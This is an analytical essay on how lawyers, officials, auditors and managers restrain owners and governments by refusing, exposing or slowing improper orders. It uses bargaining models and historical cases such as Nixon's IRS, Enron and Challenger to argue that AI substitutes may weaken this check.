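# Professional and managerial workers as a check on owners and states, and what the automation of their work does to it

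## The question, the people it concerns and the argument in five premises

Professional and managerial workers are paid for expert judgement or for directing others, and do not own the organisation they serve. They include lawyers, engineers, accountants, officials, military officers and middle managers. Owners and governments have long needed them, because an instruction from the top has little effect until someone with the right training carries it out. This makes the workers a check on power, since they can make an abusive or unlawful decision difficult, and sometimes impossible, to carry out. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and several writers have begun to ask whether the check will survive if owners and governments no longer need the workers.

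### A president and his tax commissioners

In 1971 Richard Nixon was looking for a new head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States tax agency. Tax Notes quotes a tape on which he told his aides that he wanted a man who "will do what he's told", and who would go after his enemies and leave his friends alone. The Attorney General recommended Johnnie Walters, a tax lawyer, as someone who would cooperate, and Walters got the job. On 11 September 1972 the White House aide John Dean gave Walters a list of people to audit. Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997) reports that the list had hundreds of names, including staff and donors of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election. Walters told Dean that acting on it would be "disastrous" for the agency, according to Time's *More Evidence*. He took the list to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz,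 who told him to do nothing. Walters put it in a safe and gave it to congressional investigators in 1973.

Nixon met similar resistance from the commissioners before and after Walters. Walters's predecessor, Randolph Thrower, said in an affidavit that he threatened to resign if the White House put its own security man, John Caulfield, in charge of an enforcement branch, and that the White House dropped the plan (House Judiciary Committee, *Statement of Information*, 1974). Walters's successor, Donald Alexander, announced that he would apply the tax laws without regard to party. Not everyone at the agency resisted, though. Caulfield testified that an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree, gave him tax information about the preacher Billy Graham, the actor John Wayne and others.

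If software had chosen the returns for audit, examined them and written the letters, Dean's request would have required only a change of settings. Someone would still have had to make the change, but that person would not have needed to be a tax lawyer with a reputation to lose, and Nixon would not have had to go through three commissioners looking for one who would comply.

### Who these workers are

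Writers on class who have tried to describe such people as a group have disagreed most about how much power the group has. James Burnham's *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) made the boldest claim, forecasting that managers would displace capitalists as the ruling class within about fifty years of the First World War and rule through a state that owned industry. Burnham defined managers as the people who direct and coordinate production, such as plant superintendents and, in government, the heads of bureaus. He excluded engineers and scientists as "merely highly skilled workers" with no say in how the whole process ran.

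Burnham uses a car company as his example. Its managers organise the materials, machines and labour. Its finance executives steer it towards a profit, financiers trade in it alongside their other holdings, and most stockholders only collect dividends. Burnham argued that a factory could make cars without financiers or stockholders, but not unless "someone" was managing. He added that this need not be the people who do the job today. He had a change of personnel in mind, but an AI system able to do the coordinating would also meet his condition.

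Burnham's forecast failed. Private ownership survived in the West. In Germany and the Soviet Union, which Burnham thought were closest to rule by managers, politicians gave the orders and managers carried them out. Doing indispensable work gives people little power if a ruler can easily replace them with others who are competent and obedient.

Mills (1951), in *White Collar*, described a far larger group, from corporate managers and salaried professionals to typists and sales staff, and saw almost no power in it. White-collar employees own no property to fall back on. They are "the assistants of authority", and they borrow any power they exercise from the people above them. Mills thought them politically impotent as a group because, even if they found the will to act, they would produce only separate quarrels and no movement. He may well have been right, but separate refusals can still serve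 as a check. Walters had no movement behind him. This kind of check needs only someone who is in a position to refuse and does so, although it also leaves a ruler free to remove such people one at a time.

The phrase "professional-managerial class" comes from Barbara and John Ehrenreich's *The professional-managerial class* (1977). They defined the class as salaried mental workers who do not own the means of production and whose main function is to reproduce capitalist culture and class relations. It includes teachers, social workers, engineers and middle managers. The Ehrenreichs' "very crude" estimate put it at 20 to 25 per cent of the United States population, the working class at 65 to 70 per cent and the ruling class at one or two per cent. Their later essay *Death of the Yuppie Dream*, which appeared in In These Times, again distinguished it from workers, small proprietors and wealthy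 owners.

The Ehrenreichs' account of the professions bears most directly on restraint. A profession claims knowledge that takes long training to acquire, an ethical code with a commitment to public service, and some freedom from outside interference. The knowledge and ethics justify the freedom, which professionals mostly assert against their employers. Employers have a reason to grant some of it, because a visibly servile expert cannot make a decision look objective. So the Ehrenreichs called the class subordinate and dependent but not powerless, though they did not regard it as a guardian of the public. In their history, scientific management took knowledge of production from skilled manual workers and gave it to engineers and managers. If AI now takes knowledge from engineers and managers, it will repeat that transfer one level up.

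The definition at the head of this section is narrower than Mills's and drops the Ehrenreichs' claim about what the class is for. It defines these workers by their relation to an owner or ruler who needs their skill or delegated authority.

A doctor employed by a hospital easily fits the definition. A doctor who owns a practice has the same training but doesn't fit, because they have no employer to restrain. Most American physicians still owned their practices when the Ehrenreichs wrote. Hospital doctors also have unusual backing when they refuse an order. In *AI is how bosses wage war on "professions"* (Pluralistic, 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow defines a professional as someone whose code of conduct overrides the demands of both employer and state, and notes that many professional associations can expel members who breach their code. A doctor told to harm a patient can therefore refuse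 and truthfully say that obeying might end their career.

Middle managers at a bank also belong to this group, because they direct other people and own no significant stake in the bank. But they have much less support when they refuse to approve something, because they usually have no licensing body to cite. Burnham would probably have excluded them because they work on the financial side of business.

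Theorists disagree about how to classify the staff software engineer. Burnham excluded engineers, while the Ehrenreichs included them but doubted that they had a professional's autonomy. Under the definition used here, an engineer qualifies by exercising expert judgement, and a modest grant of company shares doesn't change that because it brings no control. Doctorow says programmers used to be able to tell their bosses that a plan was stupid because programmers were scarce. He thinks they have lost that freedom as supply caught up with demand. On this view, an engineer's power to refuse depends much more on the labour market than a doctor's does.

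Public prosecutors work for a state rather than a private owner, and their judgement can stop a ruler from having someone charged. In 2025 Erik Siebert, the interim United States attorney overseeing investigations of the former FBI director James Comey and the New York attorney general Letitia James, concluded that the evidence was insufficient. The ABA Journal reports that President Trump forced Siebert out and installed Lindsey Halligan, one of his former personal lawyers, who had never worked as a prosecutor. Career prosecutors in the office voiced doubts about the cases. Halligan went before the grand juries alone and obtained both indictments within days.

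A founder who runs a company does managerial work but falls outside the group, because the founder is the person others would have to restrain. Burnham's example was Henry Ford, who at one time managed production, set policy, handled the finances and owned the stock. The distinction is less clear once a founder has sold enough shares for a board to dismiss them, and for hired chief executives generally. The Ehrenreichs put top managers in the ruling class. It seems more useful to treat a hired chief executive as an employee in relation to the shareholders and a ruler in relation to the staff, who can act as a check on the shareholders but needs a check on their own power over the staff.

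### How such people restrain power

Dean complained in a memo that almost every White House initiative at the IRS in sensitive areas met "resistance, delay and the threat of derogatory exposure". His complaint reflects three kinds of restraint. They depend on different things, and AI could weaken them at different speeds.

Withholding skill is the most direct check. Walters refused to order the audits, and Siebert refused to bring the charges. Refusal power is the loss that an owner or ruler suffers when staff decline to carry out an order, and it can differ a good deal from the staff's pay. A modestly paid official whose signature the law requires that same afternoon may have much more of it than a well-paid specialist whose work can wait a year. Refusal works only while the owner or ruler has no other way to get the order carried out.

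Whistleblowing means that an insider reveals wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it, as Walters did with Congress. It depends on what the insider knows, so a junior clerk who is easy to replace may be as dangerous to a wrongdoer as a department head. An organisation can lose this restraint without dismissing any troublemakers, because fewer people are there to see what happens.

Staffing institutions so that decisions depend on trained people's judgement is the least dramatic restraint and possibly the most effective. Dean told his superiors that the White House had failed to place Nixon's supporters in the IRS. Tax Notes explains that a 1952 reform had abolished all but one of the agency's political appointments, and that successive commissioners resisted informal pressure over the remaining posts. Officials in such an agency don't ordinarily need courage. They ask for the evidence,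 apply the usual rule and take their time, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. The effect is therefore very hard to measure, because there is no record of orders that were never given.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the worry about AI runs as follows.

1. Owners and states depend on professional and managerial work.
2. Their dependence gives the workers power to refuse, to expose and to steer.
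3. The workers have used that power against abuse often enough to matter.
4. AI can replace them in this work, and owners and states will use it to do so.
5. Nothing else supplies the same restraint.

**So:** the check on owners and states weakens.

The conclusion is comparative, since the check could weaken a great deal without disappearing and each premise could be partly true. "Abuse" needs defining because the same powers can obstruct a government acting within its rights, as Nixon believed a tax agency "dominated and controlled by Democrats" was doing to him. The argument concerns illegitimate orders, meaning orders that break the law or the constitution or come from someone without lawful authority to give them.

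Organisations that shed their experts and carried on as before would be strong evidence against the claim that owners and states depend on them. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, thought that if the White House emptied the entire government, it "wouldn't hurt the world one bit". A recent case suggests otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Admits 'Unprecedented' National Security Staffing Challenges* (2026) reports that the Justice Department section that handles counterintelligence and export controls went from 45 prosecutors to 27 in a year and a half, and that the department told Congress it faced "unprecedented personnel constraints". The department said this in a budget request, where it had reason to stress hardship, so knowing which cases the section dropped would be better evidence.

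Workers whom leaders depend on may still have little power if the leaders can replace anyone who refuses. A worker's leverage depends on what the other side would lose without that worker, and a good substitute, whether a machine or a person, reduces that loss. When six federal prosecutors resigned in Minnesota in January 2026, nearly a tenth of the office's line attorneys, the Justice Department turned to military lawyers and to prosecutors on loan from Detroit and Los Angeles, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Turns to Military Lawyers as Minnesota Prosecutors Quit* (2026) reports. If such stopgaps usually work as well as the people they replace, the power to refuse was small before AI arrived. Fear of dismissal or plain loyalty could also have kept it small.

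The historical premise is the easiest to overrate because it is the easiest to support with anecdotes. People remember Walters and the German civil servants who refused to work for the leaders of the Kapp Putsch, a failed coup in 1920, but hardly anyone remembers Acree. The premise would be much weaker if professionals mostly did as they were told, or used their position chiefly to protect their own pay and block lawful policy, even if some refused admirably.

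The premise about AI makes two claims, one about what the technology can do and one about what owners and rulers will do with it, and either could be true without the other. Doctorow thinks chatbots cannot do professionals' jobs but expects bosses to buy them anyway, because they find the idea of staff who never refuse so attractive. He was writing in January 2026, and the systems have improved since. *AI will not kill all the lawyers*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, argues nearly the opposite about the courts. It says that even a system that reasoned better than any judge would leave open who was accountable, and that no democracy would hand the state's coercive power to software that is accountable to nobody. Laws that require a human decision-maker, and that governments obey, would be strong evidence against this premise. So would AI systems that refused unlawful orders instead of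 obeying a single leader, as the argument predicts they would.

Job losses are a poor test of it, however. Aaron Renn, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?*, suggests that AI could replace some managers and put the rest under algorithmic direction, as Uber does with its drivers, so that they keep their posts but lose their discretion. He expects future presidents to meet far less resistance from career officials as a result. Although he is no admirer of the managerial class, he suspects that dismantling it this way may be worse than keeping it. Schneier on Security's *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025) explains that a civil service is large and hard to direct, whereas an executive can change an AI model's instructions with almost no effort. Its example is Ohio, which has spent five years using AI to remove millions of words of outdated or redundant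 text from its administrative code, and the same tools could remove protections that a government disliked.

Finally, other institutions might restrain owners and states. In the Comey and James cases, a federal judge, Currie, found that Halligan's appointment was defective and that she had no authority to bring the charges. Currie wrote, in a ruling that Andrew Goudsward reported for Reuters, that otherwise the government could send "any private citizen off the street" into a grand jury room. That limit does not depend on the prosecutor's skill, so it would equally bind a government that drafted its indictments with software. In Washington, grand juries have also declined to indict some of the people charged during a federal crackdown in the summer of 2025. Jurors are clearly a restraint from outside the professions, but judges are a less clear case because the state also pays them for expert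 judgement. A court staffed by software would therefore raise the original question again.

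## What bargaining power is and how a substitute changes it

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if the talks failed. Economists have a standard way to measure this and work out how a substitute changes a worker's pay and the loss a refusal causes.

### Dividing what the two sides produce

The mathematician John Nash proposed the usual solution in 1950. Suppose a worker and an employer together produce y in a year. If they fail to agree, the worker can earn b elsewhere and the employer can get r from a substitute, after paying for it. These are their outside options. Working together is worth their while only if it produces more than the two options combined, and economists call the extra amount, y − b − r, the surplus. Nash's solution is the wage that makes the two sides' gains over their outside options, multiplied together, as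 large as possible. In its general form it gives

w = b + β(y − b − r)

where w is the wage and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the worker's share of the surplus. The worker gets the outside option plus that share. The employer gets r plus the rest.

Nash derived his solution from conditions that any sensible division ought to meet, without modelling the bargaining itself. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) presents two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one they settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might collapse. As the impatience or the risk of collapse becomes very small, both models approach Nash's solution, but they give b and r different meanings. In the collapse model, b and r are what each side gets after the talks fail. In the impatience model, they are what each side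 gets while the dispute continues, and a job elsewhere affects the wage only when it beats the deal on offer. An AI system that can do the work during a strike helps the employer in both models, but one that takes a year to install may not help at all in the impatience model.

Suppose a company and its staff lawyer together produce $200,000 a year. The lawyer could earn $100,000 elsewhere. Without a staff lawyer, the company could get by on templates and occasional outside advice, worth $20,000 a year after costs. Together they therefore produce $80,000 more than they would separately, and this is the surplus. If they split it equally (β = 0.5), the lawyer earns $100,000 plus $40,000, or $140,000.

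Now an AI system comes on the market that would be worth 80 to the company in the lawyer's place. The surplus shrinks to 20 and the wage falls to 110, even if the lawyer is as good as before and the company never buys the system. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud 2019) looked for this effect in United States survey data, using an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. It found that the threat alone lowered wages, especially where unions were stronger. The formula predicts something similar, because each extra dollar of r lowers the wage by β dollars, so workers with a larger share of the surplus lose more. Arnoud's data predate today's AI systems, so they support the mechanism but are weak evidence of how large the effect is now.

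If other companies buy the system too, the lawyer's prospects elsewhere get worse. A drop in b from 100 to 80 lowers the wage again, to 100. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes this process across the whole economy, where displaced workers add to the supply of labour and push wages down.

| | b | r | Surplus | Wage | Employer's loss if the worker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 80 | 140 | 40 |
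| AI could replace the worker | 100 | 80 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Rivals adopt AI as well | 80 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 20 |

All three cases hold y at 200, which may well be wrong, because AI can make the lawyer more productive as well as more replaceable. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, argues that when AI does part of a job, the worker's contribution may become more valuable even as the firm's outside option improves. If y rises to 300 while r rises to 80 and b stays at 100, the wage is 160, which is higher than before AI, but its share of what the two produce falls from 70 per cent to 53. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that whole economies have behaved in roughly this way. They attribute 16 per cent of the growth in real wages in the United States between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share of output that went to labour. Their model has competitive markets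 and no bargaining, so it doesn't test the formula, but their result is a good reason not to assume that automation must cut pay.

### When the job ends

The job survives as long as some wage makes both sides prefer it to parting. No such wage exists when the worker's outside option and the employer's together exceed what the pair can produce, or b + r > y. With b at 100, the lawyer's job ends once the substitute is worth more than 100. If b falls to 80, the job lasts until the substitute is worth more than 120. Worse prospects elsewhere therefore make a job safer, because they make the worker cheaper to keep. *The AI Layoff Trap* credits earlier work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo with the same observation about whole economies, where lower wages reduce the saving from automation and so slow its adoption.

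This assumes that pay can fall as far as b. If a contract or a pay scale holds the wage at 140, the company keeps only 60 and will replace the lawyer as soon as the substitute is worth more than that. At r = 80, a lawyer stuck at 140 loses the job, though one who could accept 110 would keep it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, call the part of a wage above the worker's outside option, w − b, "rent", and show in their model that automation targets tasks with high rents. The lawyer's rent before AI is 40. Many professionals have bargained successfully for pay above their outside option, which gives their employers a reason to look for a machine.

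### Pay and the power to refuse

Refusal power is y − w − r, shown in the last column of the table as 40, 10 and 20 for the three cases. Between the second case and the third, the lawyer's wage falls from 110 to 100, but refusal power, the cost of losing the lawyer, doubles because the lower wage makes the lawyer a better bargain compared with the machine.

These figures also determine which improper orders the lawyer can block. Suppose the owner wants a document backdated, the lawyer refuses, and the substitute would do it. The owner can drop the idea and keep the lawyer, which is worth y − w, or switch to the substitute and get r plus the value of the backdating. Switching pays only if the backdating is worth more than y − w − r. Before AI, the lawyer can therefore block any improper order worth less than 40 to the owner. That limit falls to 10 once AI can do the lawyer's job, and rises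 to 20 when rivals adopt AI too. The owner would therefore replace the lawyer over an order worth 15 in the second case but not in the third. If the substitute also refused such orders, the owner would gain nothing by switching, so the behaviour of AI systems matters as much as their skill.

Good pay can even reduce refusal power. If the lawyer in the first case had bargained for three-quarters of the surplus, the wage would have been 160 and the company would have lost only 20 when the lawyer left. Timing often matters more, because the r used to set a yearly wage is a substitute's value over the whole year. If no substitute is ready on the day of a deadline, r is zero that day. Even at a wage of 140, the lawyer's absence then costs the company at a rate of 60 a year, and a penalty for missing the deadline can make the loss far larger than any salary. AI narrows the gap between a substitute's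 value over the year and its value on the day in a way that a pool of human applicants does not, because a company already running the software doesn't need to recruit or train anyone.

In the formula, b is what the lawyer could earn after leaving on ordinary terms, but a lawyer sacked for disobedience may spend months out of work or find other firms wary. If that lowers the fallback to 40, a lawyer paid 100 loses 60 by refusing, three times the loss the table implies. The third case therefore gives the lawyer more power to refuse than the second, but makes that power more painful to use. Savings, a spouse's income or help from others in the profession can make up some of the difference, though none of these shows up in the wage.

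### Refusing together

One person's departure often does a large organisation little harm, because colleagues can cover the work. A group can have power that none of its members has alone, and how much power it has depends on how many people the organisation can do without.

Suppose a government office has a staff of 100 but can run on 60. It stops if 41 of them refuse to work. If AI then lets the office shrink to 50 people and run on 20, stopping it takes 31. That is fewer than before but a much larger share of the staff, 62 per cent against 41. If the office shrinks to 50 but still needs 45 of them, six people can stop it, or 12 per cent. In that case, automation has made the remaining staff far more powerful, because it removed the people who could have covered for them.

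The difference is larger than it looks from the percentages. Suppose each member of staff had a 30 per cent chance of refusing a particular order, regardless of what the others did. The office of 100 would stop only about once in eighty orders. The office of 50 that can run on 20 would stop about three times in a million, and the one that needs 45 would stop more than 99 times in a hundred. Real colleagues watch each other and gain or lose courage together, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that the minimum number of staff an office needs matters much more than how many it has.

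Which case holds depends on the kind of work AI takes over. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) distinguish between automating an occupation's simpler tasks and its most complex ones. When the simpler tasks are automated, the remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people can do it, so each of them is harder to replace. When the most complex tasks are automated, more people can do the remaining work. An office that automates form-filling and keeps its specialists is heading towards needing 45 of its 50 staff. If software does the specialists' analysis and the staff mostly pass the results along, the office may be able to run on 20 people, or on people without particular training.

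Bargaining power also depends on how the remaining tasks affect each other. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which one poorly done task lowers the value of the whole. In such work, automating one task lets people spend more time on the others and raises the value of the bottlenecks that machines can't yet handle. These bottlenecks give workers leverage, and managers can create or remove them by redesigning jobs. Gans gives the example of a hospital in which AI has begun to read images. The hospital could have each radiologist both consult with physicians and oversee the model, or it could split the two tasks between specialists. Radiologists who did both could stand in for one another, while a hospital that split the tasks might depend on the only person who knows how to check the model.

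A small staff can easily lose its leverage, however. A leader who can call on ten outsiders raises the number of refusers needed in the third office from six to sixteen. The Justice Department brought in outsiders in this way when it borrowed military lawyers after the Minnesota resignations. The leader may also choose who stays. If 30 of the original 100 would refuse, a cut to 50 could remove all of them and look like an ordinary efficiency drive. And if six people can stop an office, its head has a strong reason to automate their work next, so the third case may be a stage on the way to the second.

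### Managers and the people under them

In an organisation with ranks, the same AI system can compete with some people and serve as a cheap assistant to others. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which people differ only in knowledge, the share of problems they can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", who try each problem first. More knowledgeable people become "solvers", who take the problems workers can't solve, much as managers and senior partners do. Solvers' time is scarce. If each question takes half of a solver's time, a solver can answer two, and so support five workers who can solve 60 per cent of problems alone, or ten who can solve 80 per cent.

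In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI is a large supply of identical agents, and its effects depend on how much they know. A basic AI knows about as much as a worker. It makes routine work cheap, so the best human workers become solvers, and the most knowledgeable solvers switch to supervising machines. The remaining workers compete with AI and get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banks, where other researchers found that junior analysts grew distant from senior partners as AI took over the tasks they used to share.

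An advanced AI has as much knowledge as a solver, and it pushes the weaker solvers back into routine work. In one of the paper's illustrations, knowledge is spread evenly across the population and AI can solve 85 per cent of problems. Under those settings, the model's formulas imply that pay rises from 0.36 to 0.43 units of output for the least knowledgeable person, because AI advice is cheap, and from 1.58 to 2.00 for the most knowledgeable. Pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85 for a solver with exactly as much knowledge as the AI. A middle manager can therefore lose pay while the trainee below and the partner above both gain.

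If AI can give advice but cannot do the work itself, the benefits go mainly to the least knowledgeable workers, and total output is lower. The model also assumes that there is more work to do than people and machines can get through. In an extension where computing power outstrips the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

The model is less informative about refusal. Its firms compete until they make no profit, and each could hire another person with the same knowledge at the same wage, so no employer loses anything when someone leaves. It does suggest that r rises most for the employers of people whose knowledge the machine can match. It also suggests a shift of power within the professions. A senior partner who used to need five juniors to prepare a case, any of whom might have objected to something in it, may need none. The partner then becomes harder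 for the firm's owners to replace and has fewer colleagues who might object.

Ranking knowledge on a single scale is a strong simplification. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead models humans and AI as knowing different things, so that neither ranks above the other and a mixed team can solve problems that neither could solve alone. Human knowledge can then keep its value even when AI is better on average.

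Besides their knowledge, managers may be valuable for their ability to help others work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this ability coordination and separates it from competence at tasks. Its opening example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators who are bad at both coding and writing. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone but earns 2.41 inside a firm, because better coordination lets the most productive team grow from six people to seven. These coordinators would come last on any test of individual ability, and AI would look like an easy replacement for them.

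Whether it is depends on how well AI agents coordinate. Imas and colleagues judged in October 2026 that current AI models still coordinated fairly poorly. They cite OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents on mathematical problems and find that agents trained together tend to slip into working separately. As long as this continues, experienced managers remain in demand. In the model, an AI that coordinates well enough removes the limit on how large a firm can usefully grow, and the market can then tip suddenly towards a few very large firms that run mostly on AI. Within firms that mix people and machines, job losses come gradually. Gradual losses would give staff and lawmakers time to notice that the power to refuse was shrinking, but sudden losses might not.

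### Technology or institutions

Many economists think this approach overstates the role of technology. They think that workers' power comes mostly from rules and institutions, such as unions, minimum wages and low unemployment, and that machines do little harm to workers with those protections.

Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, define worker power as the ability to raise pay above the level that would prevail without it. They trace it to unions, firms run partly in their workers' interests, and employers who pay extra to encourage effort. They distinguish it from monopsony power, an employer's ability to hold wages down because workers cannot easily leave for another job. They add up the extra pay workers receive for belonging to a union or working in large firms or high-paying industries. This total fell from 12 per cent of net value added in American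 companies outside finance in the early 1980s to 6 per cent by the 2010s.

Stansbury and Summers accept that technology and competition from low-wage countries improved employers' outside options, raising r. But they give more weight to weaker labour law and pressure from shareholders. Private-sector union membership in the United States fell from about a third in the 1950s to 6 per cent in 2019, at similar rates in industries with and without foreign competition. It also fell much further than in many countries with access to the same machines. These patterns would be hard to explain if technology were the main cause.

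Bivens and Zipperer (2024) apply the argument to AI in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They say that which side one takes in the dispute depends on the model of the labour market one accepts. In a competitive market, only one wage is possible at each level of employment, so wages change only if something such as technology shifts supply or demand. If employers have power, many wages are possible at the same level of employment, and institutions help determine which one workers get. They point to the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet low unemployment brought healthy pay rises.

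Bivens and Zipperer's best example is the "black box" that records what a long-haul truck is doing. Companies first installed it to check that drivers took their legally required rest. Later they used it to pay drivers only for time on the move. The same box could prove that a driver had spent hours queuing at a port and deserved pay for it, but the drivers lacked the power to insist on that pay. Bivens and Zipperer think that in the 1950s the Teamsters, the drivers' union, would have kept the box out of the cab.

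This evidence deserves considerable weight as an account of the past forty years, but less as a guide to what AI will do to professionals. Stansbury and Summers's measure does not capture the highest earners' gains, and the decline was larger for workers without a college degree. Employers also could never completely replace a lawyer with a cash register or a spreadsheet. Bivens and Zipperer acknowledge that AI might be the technology that finally proves them wrong, though they saw no sign of it in March 2024.

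The formula helps show what the two sides disagree about. Unions mostly raise β, the worker's share of the surplus, while AI raises r, which shrinks the surplus. When the surplus is 80, a union that moves β from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 20 to the wage. When it is 20, the same union adds only 5. Stronger bargaining therefore becomes a less effective response as the substitute improves. Better unemployment benefits raise b, which lifts the wage and makes dismissal less harmful, but also shrinks the surplus and brings the job a little closer to ending.

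A rule about who may do the work can still have a large effect, because it changes r directly. If the law required a licensed lawyer's signature on every filing, and the company had nobody else to sign, the substitute would be worth nothing however capable it was. With r at zero and b at 100, the wage would be 150 and refusal power 50, more than before AI arrived. Some collective contracts on AI try to do the same by limiting what work employers may give to machines. Institutions can therefore preserve the power to refuse if they restrict who may do the work and the owner or ruler cannot simply change them.

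How far r has risen in any real occupation is an empirical question. Early measurements of generative AI's effect on wages help answer it only indirectly, because pay and refusal power can move in opposite directions. The formula also assumes that the employer weighs gains and losses in money. A ruler who values obedience for its own sake may accept a much worse substitute, as Nixon probably would have at the tax agency. The formula does not distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. If the government would lose 40 by dismissing an official, that official has the same leverage against both.

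## How professionals and managers gained power over owners

Most occupations have never won a law protecting them from substitutes, such as a rule that only a licensed lawyer may sign a filing. Those that did had to organise and persuade a government to keep everyone else out of their work. Managers instead gained power as owners became too numerous and scattered to run their own companies.

### From occupation to profession

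*Theory and the Professions* (Freidson, 1989) defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. Some crafts have had the same control, but they train people on the job, while professions teach theory in universities. A profession therefore has full-time teachers who can also do research and renew its knowledge. Crafts, by contrast, constantly have to defend themselves against substitutes that outsiders invent. AI companies are outsiders inventing substitutes for professional work, so professions now have to defend themselves as crafts always have.

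American doctors took about 75 years to gain this control. They founded the American Medical Association in 1847 and adopted a code of ethics at the same meeting. From the 1870s they persuaded states to license practitioners, and in 1889 the Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Dent v. West Virginia*. Reformers then targeted the weaker medical schools, helped by a damning report from the educator Abraham Flexner in 1910. The number of schools fell from 131 that year to 81 by 1922, according to Paul Starr's *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982). A hospital owner who disliked a doctor's judgement could still hire another, but the new doctor would have similar training and answer to the same code.

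Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), calls a profession's hold over a set of tasks its "jurisdiction". Professions compete for jurisdiction in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. Legal boundaries are sharp and change slowly. In a busy workplace the boundaries blur, because nurses, clerks and juniors pick up much of what the professionals know. A profession can therefore lose a task in practice while still holding it in law. Abbott also thought professions struggle to keep work once it becomes routine, since other people can then show they do it just as well.

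Freidson points out that most occupations have knowledge and skill but no power of their own, so they must persuade those with power, above all the state, to protect them. To win this protection, they argue that untrained people would do harm, that the public cannot judge expert work, and that their members put clients before money. Freidson adds that their conduct rarely lives up to these claims. If this is right, professionals resist the state using privileges that the state gave them and could take back. The state seldom does so quickly. Freidson found sweeping changes only after revolutions, and even then the privileges returned in virtually every case.

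A licence also helps professionals much less against a powerful client. Freidson cites a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, which found that lawyers in large corporate firms had more money and prestige than neighbourhood lawyers but less power over their clients. This limits professionals as a check, because the clients who can do the most harm are also the hardest to refuse.

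### The signature as a veto

American law requires a company with publicly traded shares to publish annual accounts with an independent auditor's opinion of them. The auditor examines the records and can approve the accounts, approve them with reservations, reject them or decline to give an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, generally accepts only full approval. A company that cannot get it misses its filing deadline. The stock exchange may then begin to remove its shares from trading, and lenders may be able to demand early repayment. The auditor's power comes entirely from what regulators, exchanges and lenders will do without that approval, because the auditor cannot order the company to do anything.

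The company can look for another auditor, but the rules make this slow and embarrassing. The company must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, who then writes to the SEC to confirm or dispute the company's account. The new auditor has to ask the old one what went wrong, and would risk its own licence if it signed false accounts.

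Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, in October 2024 because it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management", according to the company's SEC filing. The shares fell by about a third on the day the news came out. Super Micro hired another auditor, BDO, within a month and published its accounts the following February. BDO approved the figures but found serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls. A board committee had meanwhile found no evidence of misconduct by management. Ernst & Young's refusal may not have stopped any fraud, but it cost shareholders a lot of money and forced others to examine the company.

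The accounting firm Arthur Andersen kept signing the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took Bass off the account, which allowed Enron to keep its auditor's signature. Congress responded in 2002 by having independent directors choose the auditor and by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

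Engineers have a similar veto over buildings. Cities usually do not permit a large building until a licensed engineer has stamped the structural drawings, and engineers may stamp only work that they did or supervised. But most American engineers have no stamp, because states generally exempt those who work for manufacturers from licensing. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA asked for the company's recommendation in writing, and any sufficiently senior manager could sign it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign a recommendation to launch. His superiors overruled the engineers, and a vice-president, Joe Kilminster, signed instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its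 flight, and all seven people on board died. A signature works as a veto only if the law specifies who must give it, and if everyone who could lawfully give it has more to fear from signing than from refusing.

### Public servants or closed shops

Talcott Parsons gave the best-known sympathetic account of the professions in *The Professions and Social Structure* (1939). He thought doctors wanted success just as businessmen did, but a doctor's colleagues measured success partly by how well the doctor served patients. On this account, professionals have a selfish reason to refuse an improper order, because they would lose their peers' respect by obeying.

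Magali Sarfatti Larson disagreed in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), which describes a "professional project" in which an occupation uses control of a market to turn scarce knowledge into income and status. Richard Abel made a similar argument about lawyers and stressed how they limited their own numbers. Economists such as Milton Friedman had long said much the same about medical licensing. The evidence on prices mostly supports the critics. The Obama White House's research review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), reported that stricter licensing raised prices in nine of eleven studies and improved quality in only two of twelve.

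These findings show that the public pays for professional privilege, but not whether it gets a check on power in return. In his reply to Abel, Freidson cared less about how much professionals earn than about how secure their living is, which comes from reserving the work for people with credentials, however many of them there are. He thought it almost meaningless to talk of serving the common good without the conditions that make it possible, such as a reasonably secure income. A profession could therefore admit many more people and charge less, and its members could still refuse demands from owners or the state.

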